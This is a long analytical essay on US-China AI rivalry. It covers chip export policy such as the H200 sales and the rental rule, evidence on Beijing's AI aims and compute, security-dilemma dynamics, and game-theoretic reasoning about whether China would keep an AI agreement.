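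The National Security Strategy, which the White House published in early December, says that opening American markets made China rich and powerful but did not draw it into the rules-based order. Jake Sullivan had said something close to this in 2023. In the strategy, the administration objects to Chinese subsidies, theft of intellectual property and threats to mineral supplies, and wants enough military strength to deter a war over Taiwan. It also hopes for a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", with trade focused on non-sensitive goods. Trump's first strategy, in 2017, had called China a revisionist power, meaning one that wants to overturn the existing order. The 2025 strategy drops that label and says little about Beijing's ultimate aims. It presents China mainly as a formidable and unfair competitor, whereas the Action Plan of July had described a race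 for dominance.

Within days, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware describes the chip as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Under the 2023 formula it scores about 15,800, more than three times the level at which Commerce had begun requiring licences. The US government would take 25 per cent, which early accounts described as a share of revenue. But the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government settled on a tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the tariff applies when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

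The Commerce Department put the decision into law on 15 January 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use factory capacity that American customers need.

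Officials gave reasons of relative strength, saying they wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". In 2022 Commerce wrote of China's "demonstrated intent" to use such technology for military purposes, but the 2026 preamble contains no claim about Chinese intentions. It also does not mention Huawei or Chinese dependence, which had been the administration's main public arguments for selling.

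The new policy's geographic limits fit neither a military worry nor the dependence argument. It covered only chips going to China and Macau, and officials kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Alibaba could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in Kuala Lumpur, which American inspectors could have visited more easily.

### The case for selling

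Lutnick, the White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban would turn Chinese developers into customers of Huawei. Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and most use Nvidia's programming tools. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code, so a company that can still buy Nvidia's will usually put it off. A company that can't buy them has to switch, and its engineers then find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which makes switching easier for the next company.

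Sacks added that Huawei could use the profits from a captive home market to expand and compete abroad. Huang made a similar point about a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He told senators in December 2026 that the United States does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", but that Americans should get the best chips first and in larger numbers (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, as Huang had estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion.

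The argument for selling chips to China depends on three assumptions. The first is that China's leaders may want self-reliance, but not enough to stop Chinese companies from buying better foreign chips. The second is that American restrictions strengthen this desire for self-reliance while sales weaken it. The third is that the United States can tolerate whatever China does with the extra computing power, at least when the chips are a generation old. The argument does not require China to be friendly, because a supplier also has some leverage over a hostile customer.

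China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a reason to avoid dependence. Lutnick made the problem worse by saying on television that dependence was the aim. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and pushed companies harder to stop buying the H20.

Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei only if Huawei is short of customers. If Huawei is short of factory capacity, as the controls on chip-making machines are meant to ensure, it will sell every chip it can make anyway, and each H200 sold to China will add to the country's total supply of AI chips.

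### The case against

Sullivan opposed the sales, arguing that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it. Some of Trump's former officials agreed. In July 2025 a group including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to restore the ban on the H20 chip, which they believed would greatly help China develop frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

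In the military version of the argument, selling H200s could help China's army even if it never obtained one. If Alibaba trains its models on American chips, it needs fewer of Huawei's, leaving more for the armed forces. The customer checks in the January rule would not detect this, because no H200s would have been diverted.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, expressed a much stronger belief in the committee's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called China "our foremost enemy" and spoke of keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". An opponent of sales, however, has to believe only that more Chinese computing power would be dangerous if Beijing's aims were hostile, and that nobody can be confident they are not.

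Opponents of the sales generally assume that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells, and would buy American chips only until its own were good enough. If that is right, a ban costs the United States little beyond lost sales. If a ban speeds up Huawei's progress, opponents have to weigh that strategic harm against the benefit of several years of slower Chinese AI development.

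### What Beijing did with the offer

Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks acknowledged that Beijing seemed to be rejecting the H200 and said the likely reason was that it wanted independence in semiconductors. According to reports in January 2026, China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). A month later, however, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said she did not know whether China would let any in (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Gets US License For Small Amount of H200 Exports To China*).

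By May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's AI chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that needed no special permission, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Several large internet companies had obtained about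 10,000 H200s each. According to two unnamed people, another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had included the whole stockpile, the price would have been $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what buyers were paying. Either most of the stockpile came from outside that quarter's sales or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

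The dependence argument therefore predicted the behaviour of Chinese companies quite well and that of their government badly. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. The H200 is hardest to replace in training, while inference is easier to move to other chips and gives Huawei a large market in which to improve. Beijing was using American chips where it most needed them and limiting its dependence elsewhere, much as opponents of the sales had expected.

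The small numbers should also reassure those opponents a little. A government convinced that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive would probably have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing accepted slower progress for more secure supplies, and it had good reason to, since Washington had banned the H20, allowed it again and then taxed it between April and August 2025.

China's leaders had made self-reliance a national priority in their five-year plans from 2016 onwards, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). American restrictions therefore did not create that goal, though they may have strengthened it. The same researchers counted how often developers copied open AI projects on the software site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate for projects associated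 with China rose by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. New model releases in the same weeks could account for some of that difference, and developers who adopt open software may still run it on Nvidia's chips. The study gives modest support to those who favor chip sales on how restrictions affect developers, but it does not show that sales would have changed the Chinese government's plans.

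### Chips for rent

The administration's next major rule instead restricted renting chips abroad, which Biden's controls had not restricted. A Singapore-based company called Megaspeed had provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspected it of also diverting chips to China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict it.

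Commerce released the new rule a few days later. In an unusual disclaimer, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. From 19 November, an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knew would provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold was a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, and operators had to add together data centres that worked as a single system. Those already serving Chinese customers above that level had 90 days to obtain a licence. Because officials thought diversion was more likely in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, sales of the chips to those countries now also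 needed licences, except when the buyer was American-owned. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

This is very hard to reconcile with the dependence argument. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia's chips abroad depends on American technology even more than one that owns them, because the data centre can cut off its access in minutes. Renting also gives Huawei no business. If dependence had been the goal, officials should have preferred renting to selling. They restricted renting instead, which makes sense if they thought that Chinese access to American computing power was itself the danger. Yet Morrison Foerster lists no change to the H200 policy among the rule's main provisions. Formally, Commerce would still consider letting a Chinese company own thousands of these chips in China.

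### Whether trade explains the decisions

The simplest explanation for the reversals is that Trump was bargaining and that theories about China's intentions mattered little. Lutnick and Bessent described the H20 reversal as part of the bargaining, and after Busan the US suspended a security rule in exchange for relief from China's mineral controls. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said, adding that he understood both sides.

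Bargaining explains the timing of the 2025 decisions better than either belief does, but it explains their limits less well. Trump kept Blackwell chips off the market, though they would have been a far more valuable offer. The administration also released the rule on rented chips on the day he left for Asia to meet Xi, with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. The two presidents were warm in public in Shenzhen that week but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Pressure from Congress and the Megaspeed affair probably explain the rule better than the trade talks do.

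The H200 was also a strange concession if the aim was to please Beijing. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to build its own AI processors. Washington instead offered a finished American chip, and Beijing let in very few.

The H20 decision is weak evidence of what officials believed about China, because American manufacturers urgently needed magnets in July 2025. The H200 decision is stronger evidence, because by December the truce was already in place and Beijing made no public concession in return. Trump may have hoped to preserve goodwill, and the government stood to collect a quarter of the chips' value. But a president who believed that H200s would give China's armed forces a serious advantage would be very unlikely to allow their sale for those benefits.

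## Whether China's government seeks AI dominance, and whether US pressure changes its aims

On 20 July 2017, five years before Washington restricted AI chips, China's State Council (its cabinet) released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set a goal of leading in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this document. The plan is still the best single piece of evidence on what China's government wants from AI. Because it predates the chip controls, it also helps show which Chinese aims those controls cannot have caused.

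### The goal for 2030

The State Council's AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030, China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also describes building a "first-mover advantage" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

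That is an open ambition to lead, but less clearly one to dominate, if dominance means being able to dictate terms to other countries. A country can be the main centre of an industry while others stay strong in it, and the State Council did not describe using a lead against anyone. Most of the reasons it gave were domestic, including slower growth, an ageing population and strained public services. Two other plans from around the same time have a similar emphasis. Officials meant the 2016 plan to "cultivate new momentum for economic development" (CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*) and the action plan for 2018 to 2020 to help upgrade "the real economy" (DigiChina's *Translation*).

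Some of the domestic reasons are less benign. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in public mood early and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable, which in China includes keeping the Communist Party in power. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and called for military and civilian researchers to share their results with each other. American officials' concerns about repression and military-civil fusion therefore had a basis in China's stated policy.

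China's AI ambition predates the US chip controls, but even in 2017 the State Council explained it partly as a response to other countries. It wrote that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to do the same. The White House justified its own plan in much the same way eight years later.

### What US intelligence concluded

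In March 2025, American intelligence agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to "displace" the United States as the most influential country in AI by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. In American intelligence reports, "almost certainly" normally means a probability of at least 95 per cent.

The analysts were nearly certain of a fairly modest claim, that China has a strategy. China had published one with a 2030 deadline, so they needed no secret information to know it existed. They added the word "displace", which turns a goal of being first into a goal of pushing the United States out of first place. Either goal leads to the same ranking, since only one country can be the most influential. But a government may want first place for its own benefit and regard the American loss as a side effect,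 or it may want the American loss as an end in itself. The analysts' sentence is consistent with both motives, and neither amounts to seeking control over other countries.

Beyond its sentence about AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) says that China's leaders want to shape world events in their favour and obtain "greater U.S. deference" to their interests. It also describes Beijing as "deeply suspicious of U.S. intentions" and convinced that Washington is trying to contain China and undermine party rule. The agencies expected Chinese leaders to ease tensions when doing so would help them or buy time, and judged China more cautious than Russia, Iran or North Korea about appearing too aggressive. They therefore attributed both ambition and fear to Beijing, and an official who quotes only the sentence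 about AI leaves out the fear, which American policy is most likely to affect.

### Military programmes and public money

The same agencies thought that China's armed forces probably planned to use large language models to write fake news, imitate people online and support attacks on computer networks. These plans are good evidence that Beijing wants AI for military purposes. They are weak evidence of how far its aims extend, because any large military that expects its rivals to use AI will want it too, and the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017 (Defense One, 2026). A programme to find and destroy American nuclear submarines would be stronger evidence of wider aims, since a country that only wanted to deter an attack would have less use for it.

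State spending is also large. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, an industry blog post (Raymond, 2026), reports that China's planning commission intends to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030, or around $59 billion a year. This shows that AI is a high priority, but the network's intended users are better evidence of its purpose. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, described a grid of national, local and smaller centres that would make computing power cheap for small businesses. An official plan from October 2023 called computing power "a new productive force" (CSET's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, 2023), which is how officials talk about electricity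 or railways. A government trying to build one system more powerful than any rival's would probably not put small businesses first.

### "AI Plus" and a different aim

Beijing's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", has the same emphasis. It promotes the use of AI across industries, much as the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy did for the internet. According to Transformer, it does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its most urgent aims are to grow the economy and cope with an ageing population. The planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that Chinese leaders still see AI "in a very instrumental way", as a tool for goals about five years ahead.

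This is fairly strong evidence that Beijing was not organising its AI policy around a race to superintelligence in 2025, but much weaker evidence against rivalry in general. A country that puts AI into all its factories will become richer and better able to arm itself, and the White House also wanted Americans to adopt AI quickly. There are also signs that Beijing's aims are changing. In the five-year plan of March 2026, China's leaders said they would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but AGI now appears in the country's most important planning document.

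Chinese leaders have also acknowledged that AI is dangerous. In 2017 the State Council called for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable" and for the ability to assess AI security by 2025. In Lima in 2024, Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and when he met Trump in May 2026, they agreed to set up a new government dialogue on AI. Before that meeting, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A leading state-linked think tank warned the same week that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

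Beijing could worry about AI's dangers and still want to win, as Sullivan did and many American AI executives do. "Controllable" may also mean controllable by the party, which is not the same as safe for everyone else. These statements suggest that Beijing would see a reckless race as a threat to itself, which would matter even if it wanted to come first.

### The governance plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan has 13 points on international cooperation, gives the United Nations a central role and encourages developers to share open-source AI across borders. Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.

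In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, the experts mostly see this as a bid for influence. Graham Brookie thought China ultimately wanted to replace the current international order with one centred on state control. Kenton Thibaut described years of work to win developing countries' votes in UN bodies, combined with training courses in Chinese methods of regulation and Huawei's sales of complete AI packages. On this view, the language of cooperation helps China sell AI products, which in turn help it win votes. Mark Scott saw some room for joint work, for example on technical standards and shared public health data.

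Thibaut's account of the method is convincing, but the conduct she describes is ordinary for a great power. Washington was pursuing the same goal with American products, and another contributor, Trisha Ray, said that Beijing seemed to have borrowed from an American playbook it had long criticised. The plan is good evidence that China wants to help write the rules for AI and would like them to favour state control. It provides almost no evidence about whether China would use superior AI to coerce other countries, since a government would publish the same 13 points with or without that intention.

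### How much computing power China has

If Beijing were racing to build the most powerful AI, China's data centres should show some sign of it. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of the country's largest, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images to study the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, because the amount of heat this equipment can remove limits how much electricity the chips can use. It then works out from Huawei's sales which chips the company would have had available to install.

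They estimated that Huawei was running about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips at Horinger, along with 8,000 older ones. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the group's directory entry for the site, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

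China may have a larger site than Horinger. A single unnamed source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* says the AI company Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt its computers use. At that rate, a full gigawatt would give Z.ai about 480,000, or some 40 per cent of Colossus 2's total, before allowing for the electricity used for cooling. The gap with Colossus 2 would then be much smaller than Horinger's, though Z.ai may not yet have the chips this would require.

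National totals are harder to compare because countries measure them differently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems worldwide, puts about three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Other estimates of the American share are as low as half.

These figures make it unlikely that China could soon dominate AI through sheer computing power, but they describe capabilities, and a country can want something it lacks the means to get. Nor does the shortage prove that China never wanted more computing power, because American policy created it. The export controls were supposed to have this effect. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and identifies the controls as the main limit on Huawei's growth. The Council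 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

How China distributes its chips is better evidence of its aims than how many it has, because US export controls explain the shortage but not the distribution. A government racing to build superintelligence would have more reason to pool its chips when they are scarce, since spreading them across the country might leave no laboratory with enough. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise compute, and called such a move a necessary condition for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

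The Chinese government has not pooled the country's chips, but this doesn't settle whether it seeks AI dominance, because the US government has not pooled American chips either. Washington declared a race and left private companies to compete in it, and Beijing could do the same. The leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have had much less money than their American competitors. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. US export controls restrict chips rather than money, so a determined government could have closed more of the funding gap, although extra money is less useful to a company that cannot buy the chips it wants.

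### Whether the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting global dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

He criticises a story in which AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, the leading country pulls away, and it then keeps or widens its lead indefinitely. The argument against this story has two parts. The first is that China's government has neither described gaining such a lead as a goal nor behaved as though it were one. Most of the evidence for this appears in the previous pages. The second part concerns the people who told the story.

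Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces that second part. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, used China's progress to argue for more federal research money and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In 2024 opponents of a Californian AI safety bill said it would let China take the lead.

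This history is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false, since a company can benefit from a warning that is true. The argument therefore depends on the evidence about China's own conduct, which supports it fairly well for the race to superintelligence. That evidence doesn't support extending the argument to the wider competition for AI leadership, which the State Council announced in 2017 without prompting from Silicon Valley. Much of the dispute comes from people using the word "race" for both.

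The first of three serious replies is that official texts can hide a government's aims. A secret project is possible, and Beijing would be unlikely to announce a plan for military supremacy. But China's leaders also use public plans to tell ministries, provinces and companies where to put money and people. If they wanted the whole country to race to AGI, leaving AGI out of the plan would make the race harder to organise. A secret effort would have to be separate from these plans, and it would still need data centres too large to hide easily from satellites. The reply also weakens the case that China seeks dominance, because anyone who dismisses "AI Plus" on the grounds that official documents are unreliable cannot then treat the 2017 plan as a reliable statement of that aim.

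The second reply is that China's low compute may be a result of the controls rather than a lack of ambition. This is correct for total compute.

The third, and probably the most important, is that aims can change as AI improves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays urged the United States to race, wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Even one of the best-known advocates of racing was thus describing a Chinese effort that he expected but had not yet seen. Ó hÉigeartaigh, on the other side of the debate, concedes it is plausible that AI will at some point reach a stage where the leader can keep its advantage. A government that treats AI like electricity today might then have strong reasons to want the best system first, and AI systems already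 do an important part of AI engineering. A policy written in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what Beijing will want in 2028.

### How a security dilemma would work

If China's aims can change, American conduct may be one of the things that change them. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which each government's precautions look like threats to the other. Applied to AI chips, it would run as follows:

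1. American officials cannot be sure what China would do with advanced AI, so they restrict its access to chips as a precaution.
2. Chinese officials cannot be sure that the American aim is limited. They see a rival holding back a technology that their economy needs, and conclude that it wants to keep China weak.
3. They respond by building their own chips, moving developers away from American products and finding ways to put pressure on the United States.
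4. American officials see a rival working hard to escape their controls, treat this as confirmation of what they feared, and tighten the rules.

The two countries can escalate their AI competition without either government seeking dominance, if each is unsure of the other's aims and would rather overestimate the threat than underestimate it. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in May 2026 that the harder each country seeks safety through a technological lead, the less safe both may become, unless they agree on common limits.

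AI makes a country's intentions harder to judge than many older technologies did. An observer can usually tell a defensive coastal fort from an offensive landing ship, but the same chips can be used to train a medical model or plan a cyberattack, so buying them reveals little about the buyer's aims. The belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will win permanently also does harm by making it seem dangerous to wait for better evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China may feel compelled to race if this belief takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

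Pressure can also affect which officials win arguments inside a government. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening line on global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, relayed by someone who doubts the narrative of a US-China AI race, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to change Chinese policy without changing Xi's views.

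A desire for dominance that doesn't depend on US pressure could also explain China's behavior. Leaders with that aim would build chips and resist controls at every step, just as the security dilemma predicts, but American restraint would give them time instead of reassurance. The four steps show that fear alone could produce the spiral, but they don't establish whether the US and Chinese governments are acting only from fear.

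### How China responded to the controls

China's responses to US pressure offer some evidence, provided they are separated from what it was already doing. The AI chip controls of October 2022 are an imperfect dividing line, because American pressure on Chinese technology started earlier, with the listing of a military supercomputing university in 2015 and Trump's campaign against Huawei in his first term. A plan from 2017 could therefore be a response to earlier American pressure, though not to the chip controls.

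| Response | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic AI chips | In 2017 the State Council lists high-end chips among China's weaknesses | Huawei sells about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by March 2026 | DigiChina; Cottier and Bye |
| Open models | Officials adopt open source as a principle in 2017 and support open-source communities in the five-year plan that began in 2021 | Chinese companies release many more models for anyone to download, and "AI Plus" calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem | DigiChina; Jin and colleagues |
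| Rare-earth restrictions | China already dominates the supply | Beijing announces sweeping controls in autumn 2025 and suspends them after the Busan meeting | SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* for the link to chip sales |

China clearly wanted its own chips before the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, traces its protection of domestic technology back even further, to when it pushed out Google in the 2010s. The controls made self-reliance more urgent without changing the aim much, and Beijing came to put it ahead of faster progress in AI. Before 2022, Chinese laboratories could buy the best American chips while the government subsidised local ones, so pursuing self-reliance did little to hold them back. Afterwards it began to slow them down. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Beijing nevertheless restricted imports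 of the H200 when Trump offered it.

As the H200 episode suggested, that order of priorities fits badly with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. But a government seeking dominance might accept the same delay if it thought nobody could win for another ten years, so these priorities are stronger evidence against an urgent race for dominance than against a slower pursuit of it.

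The growth in open models is harder to interpret. Chinese companies released far more of them after 2022, and Z.ai and Moonshot, which had kept some of their models closed, became more open. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese researchers also worked more on methods that save computing power. They suggest that models anyone can run and modify become more valuable when a government may lose access to foreign technology. But OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the October 2022 controls, and the boom that followed would have produced many more Chinese models anyway. The boom explains less well why so many were open, but that could have a simpler commercial reason, since a little-known company can attract users by giving its product away.

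Whatever the cause, giving away all these models, like giving away R1, suits a bid for influence better than a bid for exclusive control.

The rare-earth restrictions are the clearest case of China retaliating against US pressure. Beijing tightened them soon after the American rule on subsidiaries and suspended them when Washington suspended the rule. Earlier in 2025, by Lutnick's account, Washington had to resume Nvidia's chip sales to restart Chinese shipments. These episodes are good evidence that China's conduct responds to American policy, but they reveal little about what Beijing wants from AI, because a government with modest aims and one that sought dominance would both use the strongest leverage they had.

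There is good evidence that US pressure changed China's methods, timing and urgency, but little that it changed China's ultimate aims. The 2030 goal and the push for self-reliance predate the US controls. Nothing in the record shows that the controls made China want to dominate AI, or that removing them would end its wish to lead.

### What would separate the two readings

One reading is that China's government is determined to dominate AI and is held back by a lack of chips. The other is that it mainly wants prosperity, security and a large say in the rules, and becomes more competitive when Washington threatens those aims. Speeches, plans and new Chinese chip factories will not show which reading is right, because a government with either set of aims would publish much the same documents and build more factories.

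The most useful indicator of China's aims is how Beijing uses its best chips as Huawei makes more of them. Taking chips from companies and cities to supply a single frontier project would suggest that the state seeks dominance, because it would sacrifice economic benefits it has promised for years. The evidence would be stronger if officials also stopped companies from publishing their best models, since China would be giving up foreign users for secrecy. If supply grew and the chips kept going to factories, hospitals and small businesses, the claim that only a chip shortage restrains China would be hard to defend.

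If Beijing pooled its chips, the timing would matter as much as the act itself. In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved to close three routes that Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones (Parekh 2026, in the technology newsletter *AI*). Pooling in the following months could mean either that a frightened government was protecting its last good laboratories or that an ambitious one was doing what it had always intended.

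The same decision would be much stronger evidence of China's aims if it came during a long period of American restraint, because fear would no longer explain it so well. The H200 offer did not test this fairly, because Chinese officials had little reason to expect it to last. A better test would be several years of eased export controls that they could rely on, perhaps in return for inspections of the data centres that received the chips. This would be risky for Washington, since a Chinese government seeking dominance would accept the chips and use the time to pursue it.

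## Whether China would keep an AI agreement

The case for an agreement depends on how likely the other government is to keep it, and on how badly a government fares if only it complies. Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on the most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values mirror them.

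| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is greater than 2/3. A president who put the chance at 60 per cent would race, although both countries would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither side gains by cheating a partner who is certain to cooperate, but doubt about whether the other will cooperate can be enough to cause a race.

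If inspectors would notice Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to recover some of the lost ground, the value of being cheated rises from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3p, which is better than racing whenever p is greater than 1/2. The same president, who still puts p at 60 per cent, would now hold back because being cheated would do less harm.

If racing alone is worth 5 in the original table, because the winner gains a decisive lead, then racing is worth 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from holding back at every possible value of p, so the president would race even if China were certain to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections that only reduce the loss from being cheated don't change the choice, because they raise the value of holding back only to 1 + 3p. Evidence about China's honesty wouldn't change the decision of someone who believes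 the winner gains a decisive lead, and that person should expect Beijing to cheat too if Chinese leaders believe the same.

Inspections can still help if they catch cheating early enough to deny the cheater its gain. Suppose they do so half the time, and both countries then race and get 2 each. Trying to race alone is then worth 3.5 on average and being cheated is worth 1, so holding back is again better when p is above 2/3.

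Real governments also make such choices repeatedly, and one that breaks an agreement may not be offered another. A decisive prize weakens this restraint too, because the winner would have less need of later agreements. The AI Action Plan described a race for dominance but gave no reason to expect a permanent lead. If a lead lasts only months or a few years, the original table describes the choice better, and China's record of keeping agreements matters a good deal.

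### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent is the agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two leaders also set up a hotline and a regular dialogue on cybercrime. Obama's officials had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, so Xi had a strong reason to agree.

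The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye linked the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American measures, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The agreement may at most have prolonged the decline. Another security company, CrowdStrike, recorded attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement's announcement.
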